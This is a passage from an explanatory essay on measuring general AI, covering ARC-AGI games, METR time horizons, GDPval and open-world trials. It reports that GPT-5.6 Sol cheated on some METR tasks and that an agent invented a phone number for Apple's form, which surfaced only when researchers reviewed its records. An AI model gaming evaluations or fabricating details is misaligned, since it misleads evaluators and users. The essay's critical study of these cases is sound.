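Psychologists have checked their tests on people, and Hernández-Orallo argues that one can't apply them directly to machines. As with the bar exam, the same score may mean different things for a person and a machine. A person who can repeat a long string of digits backwards is probably good at other mental tasks too. A language model can do the same with a much longer string because the digits are in the text it is processing, but we can infer little from this about how well it reasons.

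The same problem affects the list of abilities. Factor analysis groups skills that vary together among people. Hernández-Orallo points out that it may group two quite different skills merely because they correlate in humans, and separate similar ones because different parts of the brain handle them. He prefers a list of 14 abilities he developed with Karina Vold from research on people, animals and AI. They separated two abilities wherever they could conceive of a system mastering one and failing at the other. This seems a better rule for systems with uneven abilities, though people will disagree about what is conceivable.

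He also worries that developers can build or train a system specifically for a test, and that machines may use far more data and computing power than the people they are compared with. Researchers have built programs that excel at IQ-test problems such as number series and can do nothing else. The Winograd Schema Challenge was meant to test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. In "Ann thanked Beth because she had helped", for example, a reader has to know something about gratitude to see that "she" is Beth. Several AI systems did very well without common sense, by picking up statistical patterns in the wording of the questions.

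One of his objections is somewhat weaker now. Writing before ChatGPT, he noted that when people said AI could do both A and B, they usually meant that one system did A and another did B. Today a single language model can attempt nearly every written test that a person can, so it makes more sense to profile one system's abilities.

Fourati argues the opposite from the correlations among human abilities. If people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, the abilities probably support each other, so a general system should need all of them. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with no long-term memory storage. A pattern among people doesn't show what a machine needs for a particular task. Memory may still be essential for other tasks, such as a project that lasts for weeks, but showing that requires testing the system on such projects.

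The papers proposing the three schemes anticipate some of these problems. Morris and colleagues warn that many psychological tests may not be valid for computers and say researchers should check them first. They expect open-ended and interactive tasks to be more realistic but harder to grade. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point, because some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines and machines probably have abilities people lack.

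Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on human tests, but they test the narrow abilities separately, so they don't have to assume that a system with one ability has the rest. They also suggest rewording questions or asking similar ones, to catch systems that have trained on the originals, and they usually treat passing a particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient. These precautions would help against tricks like those used on the Winograd questions, but they don't show that the abilities that matter in people are the right ones to test in a machine.

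### When a workaround counts as an ability

A related dispute is whether a system has an ability if it relies on a workaround. A model that can't store new memories can reread the whole record of a project each time it answers, or search through notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. But under the principle of judging capabilities and not processes, a system that reliably remembers last week's conversation has long-term memory, whether the information is in its parameters or in a file. People also use written records, such as diaries, to remember things. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its tools, so they would presumably count memory stored in a file.

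The answer can change the verdict. The system with 100% in nine domains might also score 100% in the tenth if a file of notes counts, but its minimum stays at 0% if the file doesn't count. Hendrycks and colleagues' best argument is practical. They say that rereading everything takes a lot of computation, can overload the system's attention, and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. Testers can check this by giving such a system tasks of that length.

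Burnell and colleagues say that tests of cognitive ability are no substitute for trying a system on the work it will do. A profile may help to explain why a system failed, but trials in real use are a better guide to whether to deploy it and to its likely economic effects. Morris and colleagues, for example, rated the image generator DALL-E 2 Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. But they thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users found it too hard to write instructions that produced its best pictures.

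## Tests in unfamiliar interactive environments

A profile of abilities mostly records what a system can already do. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence should instead record how well a system learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge and amount of practice. A test based on this definition has to give the system unfamiliar tasks and measure how quickly it becomes good at them.

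### Why skill is weak evidence

Chollet objects that most AI benchmarks measure skill without accounting for how much knowledge or training went into it. Similarly, two people could get the same mark in a Spanish exam when one started learning a month ago and the other has lived in Madrid for five years, but the first is probably the better learner. A developer can make a system good at almost any known task by building in knowledge of it (which Chollet calls priors) or by giving it more training examples (experience). With unlimited amounts of either, he argues, a system could be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still have almost no ability to handle new ones.

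Chollet therefore wants testers to control for both priors and experience. If two systems start with similar priors and get similar experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. His definition also accounts for how far the test differs from what the system has practised. Like Majumdar, Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence applies only to a stated range of tasks. For general AI, he would use the human range of tasks and have machines start with roughly the same basic knowledge as people.

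His formal version uses algorithmic information theory, the field behind Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but treats efficient learning as one sign of it. An old judge who has become slow to pick up new skills may still be very intelligent in the ordinary sense. For a general system, though, the ability to learn matters more than skill at any particular task, because nobody can list in advance every task it will face.

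Researchers had tested programs on games long before this. From 2005, the General Game Playing competition gave programs the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before they had to play it. In the 2010s, many laboratories tested programs on old Atari games, though the programs usually practised each game for far longer than a person would.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry, and people take about 30 seconds to solve one, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That paper comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and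 Mike Knoop founded to run competitions on the puzzles.

AI systems did badly on these puzzles for years. The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20% of them, using a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger barely helped. Scores rose in 2024, when the leading competition entry reached 53.5% by continuing to train its model during the test. That year, OpenAI's first reasoning models also did much better than ordinary language models.

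ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people took about five minutes per puzzle. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 95.0%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

A high score on these puzzles doesn't require a general system. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, describes a model that reached 45% on the first version with only 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a modern language model.

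The puzzles had also become more familiar to models. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta. ARC uses this numbering, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The foundation concluded that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material.

Keeping the test puzzles secret does not solve this problem. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of practice puzzles, the model may have seen some that closely resemble the secret ones, even though nobody leaked them. The foundation believes something like this happened to both versions, whether or not developers intended it.

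### Playing without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A model learns from its prompt that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply, but it has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

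The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes one of the games, cd82. The screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a small picture. One key rotates the container and another pours paint. A player will soon notice both effects by trying the keys, but must also realise that the picture is the target and that the container's direction affects where the paint goes. The player can then plan a sequence of turns and pours to reproduce the picture.

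Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified what the first key did by its fourth move and what the second did by its sixth, but it never combined the two findings to work out how to copy the picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a different mistake in another game, ls20, which involves combinations of keys. It identified the game as possibly Breakout, an arcade game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and its knowledge of existing games made it worse at this new one. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the whole benchmark and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

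To stop players from relying on what they already knew, the designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The 110 private games, which the foundation uses for its scores, are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly work in different ways.

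Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows the player roughly how the game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Difficulty is supposed to come from these combinations, not from bigger boards or obscure rules.

### Scoring by actions

In a 2025 preview of the benchmark, the foundation ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, as *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains. A program could take up to 96,000 steps in a game. The winner, which scored 12.58%, used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then explored as many as it could, relying on chance to win.

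The final version penalises this approach. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, the system's score for the level is:

(h / a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%, but the foundation stops a run at five times the human number of actions, mainly to save money. A system that takes fewer actions than the person gets a small bonus, which can make up for inefficiency on other levels but can't raise a game's score above 100%.

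Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A system that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 40%. If it took twice as many actions as people on each of those levels, it would score 10%. If every game had six levels, a system that matched people on the first level of each and got no further would score about 5%. Models that scored below 1% were therefore usually failing even the introductory levels or completing them very inefficiently.

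Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move without losing points. This fits Chollet's definition, which concerns how much experience a system needs, but the score doesn't reflect the large difference in cost between models and people. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The people in the foundation's tests earned about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it.

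### What the human baseline means

The foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and gave each candidate game to ten of them, without instructions. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level, so its frequent claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. For many games, six or more people completed every level. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

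The number h is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed a level. If five people completed it, h is the number taken by the third most efficient. People who gave up don't count, so somebody who failed to finish several games would score well below 100%, and a system that scores 100% has done something that most of the people tested probably could not.

The foundation originally used a stricter standard, the second-best of the ten players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led under that standard with 0.37%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. After the foundation revised its scoring in April, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%. The change made little difference when every model scored near zero, but the choice of standard would matter much more for a system close to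 human level.

### From 0.50% to 100%

Scores rose extremely quickly during 2026. The table distinguishes between two harnesses, because they produce very different results.

| Date | System | Standard harness | Harness with the provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (as rescored in April) | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
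| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for November come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small news site. ARC Prize lists the higher scores without saying which harness produced them, but Faisal attributes the 100% score to the provider's context management.

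ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its own context management, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average it used about half as many. ARC Prize also found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even after learning to win.

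In its notes, Astra recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned, using a compact shorthand that it invented for each game. When the foundation also let it run code, it wrote small programs to help it play. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding its way around, then added others for fighting and for predicting where the patrols would go.

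Chollet had said in the spring that rapid improvement on the benchmark would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. But developers had several months to train models on games of this kind. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. When Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games, it improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

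Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, some of the improvement came from experience that the score doesn't count, because the number of actions measures how much a system has to learn during a game but not how many similar games it played in training. The foundation says it will discount gains from training aimed at the benchmark "to the extent possible", but outsiders usually can't tell what a company has trained its model on.

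The result is still meaningful because the private games differ from the public ones, and a model that has learned to explore, guess the rules and revise its guesses has learned something useful. The benchmark also measures something that the older puzzles didn't. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. However, Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Most competition entries are systems built for the purpose, so a score in the seventies may not require much generality.

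### The harness dispute

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model gets a new request for each move, and the harness determines what the model keeps from earlier moves. The standard harness keeps notes from the model's visible replies but not the model's hidden reasoning. The other harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses the older parts of a long conversation, a process called compaction.

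OpenAI argued in July that the standard harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse than it was. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol completed all six levels, and its overall score on the benchmark was 38.3%. News reports compared this with its official score of 7.8%, but the two numbers may come from different sets of games, because the increase would be almost fivefold and OpenAI claimed only to have tripled the score.

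The foundation uses the standard harness mainly to make comparisons fair, by giving every company's model the same conditions, and to prevent human designers from doing the model's work. A team at Duke University built a harness while looking at three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on other games. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness evidently contained strategies that suited some games and not others. The foundation also published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

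OpenAI's settings differ because they contain no knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted this distinction. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes results for both harnesses.

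For GPT-6 Astra, context management mattered more than the amount of reasoning. It scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort. Its 99.9% run also cost less than its 62.7% run. It seems reasonable to let a machine remember why it made its last move, since a person playing a game can. However, the standard harness does let the model write its reasons down, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to win that way. The large gap suggests that Astra was not very good at deciding what to write.

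The better harness depends on the claim. A comparison between two companies' models should use the standard harness, or at least the same kind for both. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had done so. A claim that a system is AGI is usually about the whole product, including its memory, so the Provider Adapter is the more relevant test.

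A harness from anyone else needs more scrutiny. For example, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The foundation doesn't verify such results by default. If the company used the public games, the score is weak evidence of how its system would do on unfamiliar ones.

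### What the games leave out

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games make the same basic demands as real tasks, and calls the games the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. They are certainly a better test than most benchmarks of whether a system can handle unknown rules and goals, because the system has to decide what to try, draw conclusions from the result, and work out what it should be aiming for.

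The games barely test most other properties of environments. Nothing happens until the player moves, so a system can think for an hour without missing anything. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect. People can finish most games within a few minutes, and one of the longer levels takes about 50 actions, so a mistake has no consequences weeks later. In the 16-cell test, the games would fall into at most two cells, depending on whether they hide anything besides their rules.

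Some games contain guards or other objects that act as if they had goals, but none contains people, who might lie, get bored or change their minds. The player can't hurt anyone or break anything. A player who makes a wrong move may lose a life but can restart the level, and some games let the player undo a move. A surgeon or an electrician learning a new procedure can't explore so freely. The games also use no language, which makes the comparison with people cleaner but excludes most of what people do at work.

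When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it likewise said that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. After Astra's result, it called the model a major advance but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. It explained that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals, and don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". A failure on the benchmark is therefore more informative than a success, as with Russell's definition.

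Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, to test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Others have started to check whether success in the games carries over to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the model that had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

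## Long tasks and real work

Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person a few minutes, but much human work takes days or months. A system that does well for ten minutes can still lose track of its aim over a week. Some researchers therefore measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, and others by whether it can do work that people pay for.

### General for a given time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) suggested treating AGI as a matter of degree. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. He sets aside how long the system itself takes.

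| t | Tasks at which the system must beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising an object in a picture, answering a trivia question |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, blurring part of a photograph |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, learning the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, developing a new app |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, becoming proficient in a new field |
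| 1 year | Almost everything |

Two people who disagree about whether a system is an AGI might agree that it is a 1-hour AGI but not a 1-month AGI. They would then disagree only about how long t must be for a system to count as an AGI. In 2023, Ngo thought that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

The scale is useful only if length is a large part of what makes tasks hard for machines. Ngo gives several reasons to think it is: people also struggle to stay coherent over long periods, a language model gets further from anything in its training data the longer it works on something, and training a model on long tasks takes more computation and time.

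One commenter objected that the kind of task matters more than how long it takes. He had spent a month or two designing an unusual laser sensor, and doubted that language models could ever do that kind of work. But he expected a model to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book fairly soon, which would also take a person about a month. Ngo replied that he didn't expect models to become capable of all one-month tasks at once, only closer together than people would otherwise think. Another commenter pointed out that becoming a surgeon takes much longer than a year, so a 1-year AGI might still be unable to learn a new profession.

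Ngo also extends the scale to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any n people working together for time t, which comes closer to Russell's definition. But he doesn't list the tasks, so nobody can use his definition alone to work out a system's t.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a narrower but more definite measure called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

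METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. If nobody has finished a task, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.

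Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR assumes that the chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. It measures length on a logarithmic scale, which means that going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten hours to twenty. METR (2026) gives a formula for this curve, which is equivalent to:

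p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- p is the model's chance of success.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the 50% time horizon.
- β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

For example, on METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon and 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon, so making a task 10.7 times as long (289 minutes instead of 27) divides the odds by four. This gives a β of about 0.58.

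A 24-hour task is about five times as long as the 50% horizon. With this β, the model should succeed once for about every 2.6 failures, or about 28% of the time. The same calculation gives 71% for a one-hour task. The curve is quite flat, so a model with a horizon of nearly five hours still fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks.

Taken literally, the curve would also put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but METR's data can't support such a number. METR (2026), a note by a main contributor to the original study, estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 very different tasks of each length. Almost none could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect model would never reach 99%.

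A time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long the model can work on its own. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may work for only an hour or two. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

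### Running out of long tasks

METR's estimates rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). In May, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours.

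To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 5 hours to 66. The estimate of 12 hours also depends heavily on METR's choices. If METR used only its private tasks, the estimate would fall to just over 7 hours, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

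Better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it falls to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

In June, METR gave three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon but considered none of them robust, because the model had cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. An employer would presumably choose the first, since work that only looks finished is no use. But the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating, so 11 hours may understate its ability.

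METR released new results in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on programming. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

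### Whether software can stand for other work

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method elsewhere, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio held, a model with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes on such visual tasks. METR's January note puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

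A system therefore has many horizons, and a tester who wants one number for general ability has to choose between the average and the minimum, as with profiles of cognitive abilities. Software tasks are also especially favourable to AI systems, because developers can train models on any task that a program can mark, and METR's original tasks are all of this kind.

Even within software, METR's tasks differ from most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR itself had acknowledged. The original tasks never involve working with or competing against anyone else, and few of them punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. In later work, METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. The January note also has no explanation for why, on a benchmark of paid freelance programming,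 the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it, even though a higher price should usually mean more hours of work.

Witkin concludes that the measurements provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers. This is a fair objection to equating a 12-hour horizon with a day and a half of anyone's job, but it goes too far if it also dismisses the trend. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by the same factor, each model's horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would be the same. In its note, METR defends the long-run trend, a doubling every six or seven months, rather than the exact figure for any model.

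AI companies' internal records can be used to check this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

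If success on this work falls as tasks get longer, roughly as METR assumes, the agents' 50% horizon in October was about two hours, much shorter than the 12 hours METR had estimated for a model released in February. The gap is larger at 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and says projections based on METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long.

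These comparisons are rough. Naam adjusted OpenAI's data himself, and his projections rely on scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of direct measurements. The hours may not be comparable either. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that someone who knows the field well might work up to ten times faster. A task that METR calls ten hours long could then take an OpenAI researcher one hour. However, dividing Naam's ratios by ten still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. Researchers may also give agents harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

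### Defining AGI by paid work

Another approach defines AGI by the value of the work it can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar standard, the employment test, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). It replaces Turing's game with the jobs people ordinarily do. Machines reach human level when they can do these jobs acceptably, and until then, the share they can do measures their progress.

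Nilsson's standard is lower than OpenAI's in one way, because a machine can pass his test for a job by doing it about as well as an ordinary employee, without outperforming anyone. It is higher in another, because OpenAI requires only "most" of the work. OpenAI doesn't say whether that means most jobs, most hours or most wages. These measures can give different answers, since a country may have far more cleaners than surgeons but pay each surgeon many times as much.

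*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a more practical version, the "Turing-AGI test". The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, which the candidate doesn't know about in advance. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. An AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional.

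This test includes much that METR's original tasks leave out, such as talking to people and learning on the job. A developer also can't train a system on the test questions, because the judge hasn't written them yet. But Andrew Ng doesn't say how many jobs a system must pass, and a good week in a call centre is weak evidence that a system could work as an accountant. The result also depends on the judge, who might pick an unusually easy or hard job. The test excludes physical work, which makes up much of the economy.

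Andrew Ng said it would be good if every system failed the test. He thinks companies exaggerate how close they are to AGI, and that a public failure would lower expectations before they caused a crash in investment. This is a reason to run the test, but also to have judges who don't favor either result.

### Documents and whole projects

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well AI models do valuable work. It covers 44 occupations that mostly involve computer work, including lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers, from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A task might be to write a legal brief, make a spreadsheet or plan a patient's care. The model gets instructions and any files it needs, and produces a document or other file that would take a professional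 about seven hours on average.

Another expert then compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half the time, and GPT-5 did so about 40% of the time. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83% for GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4's score of 83% means that experts judged its work at least as good as a professional's in 83% of comparisons, not that it can do 83% of jobs. Because ties count, two equally good professionals would each score a little over 50%. If they tied 10% of the time, each would win 45% and score 55%.

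Newer scores are harder to compare. OpenAI's charts use an internal second version of the test for GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blog thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) says that others commonly report GDPval-AA, a variant that a language model grades. Using a model as the grader is cheaper but gives up the experts' judgement, which was the test's main advantage over a benchmark that a program marks.

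The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, produced very different results. It consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, such as animating an advertisement, designing a product or building a small video game. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. An AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

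The best agent in the first results, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, although it had matched or beaten professionals in about 40% of comparisons on GDPval, so its performance depended heavily on the choice of test. These scores are more than a year old and don't show how the systems of late 2026 would do.

Part of the reason is that the tests contain different kinds of work. Many GDPval tasks call for text, slides or spreadsheets, which language models produce well. The freelance projects include far more animation, 3D design and audio, which require an agent to check how its work looks or sounds. Common failures included videos that ended too early, missing files, and files that would not open.

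A whole project also has more ways to go wrong. If a project has ten parts and a system has an 80% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 11% of the time. A grader comparing two reports may prefer the one that contains a mistake, but a client who ordered a working game can't use one that crashes on the second level. So a system can be good at most parts of a job long before it can reliably do the whole job.

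Neither test covers most economically valuable work. GDPval includes larger occupations but mostly tests separate tasks within them. The Remote Labor Index tests complete projects, but freelance design is a small part of the economy. Both give the system fixed instructions, so neither tests whether it can find out what a client wants when the client isn't sure.

### Watching one real task

Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations" for work that a benchmark can't easily include. Researchers give an AI agent one or a few long tasks in the real world and study closely what it does. The tasks would take a person days or weeks, and success may be hard to define precisely. People can help if the agent gets stuck for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA.

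Anthropic and Andon Labs earlier put a Claude agent in charge of a small office shop, where it set prices, managed stock and dealt with customers. Newer models later ran the shop at a profit, but journalists at the Wall Street Journal still persuaded the agent to give everything away. A benchmark with a fixed set of customers might have missed this weakness, because the journalists could keep trying new arguments until one worked.

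In their own first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to publish an iPhone app on Apple's App Store. They chose a simple app because they were less interested in the programming than in everything else a developer has to do. The agent had to write a privacy policy and put it on the web, prepare pictures for the store, fill in Apple's forms and pass a review by people it didn't control.

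The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The whole trial cost about $1,000, but only about $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent most of the rest checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, it changed its approach without being told to and cut the cost of checking from $35 an hour to $3.

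The agent made two significant errors. It couldn't find login details it had already been given, so a researcher had to help. It also made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and the researchers discovered this only when they later reviewed its records. The finished app worked well, apart from a sound switch that did nothing. People stepped in four other times, each because of Apple's rules or faults in the set-up.

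Ngo predicted in 2023 that by the end of 2025 AI would be able to design, program and distribute whole apps on its own, except the most complex ones. The trial took place a few months after that date, but it doesn't show that he was right, because the app was simple and the agent still needed some help. Apple's reviewers also raised no objections, so the trial didn't test whether the agent could respond to criticism or work out the reason for a rejection.

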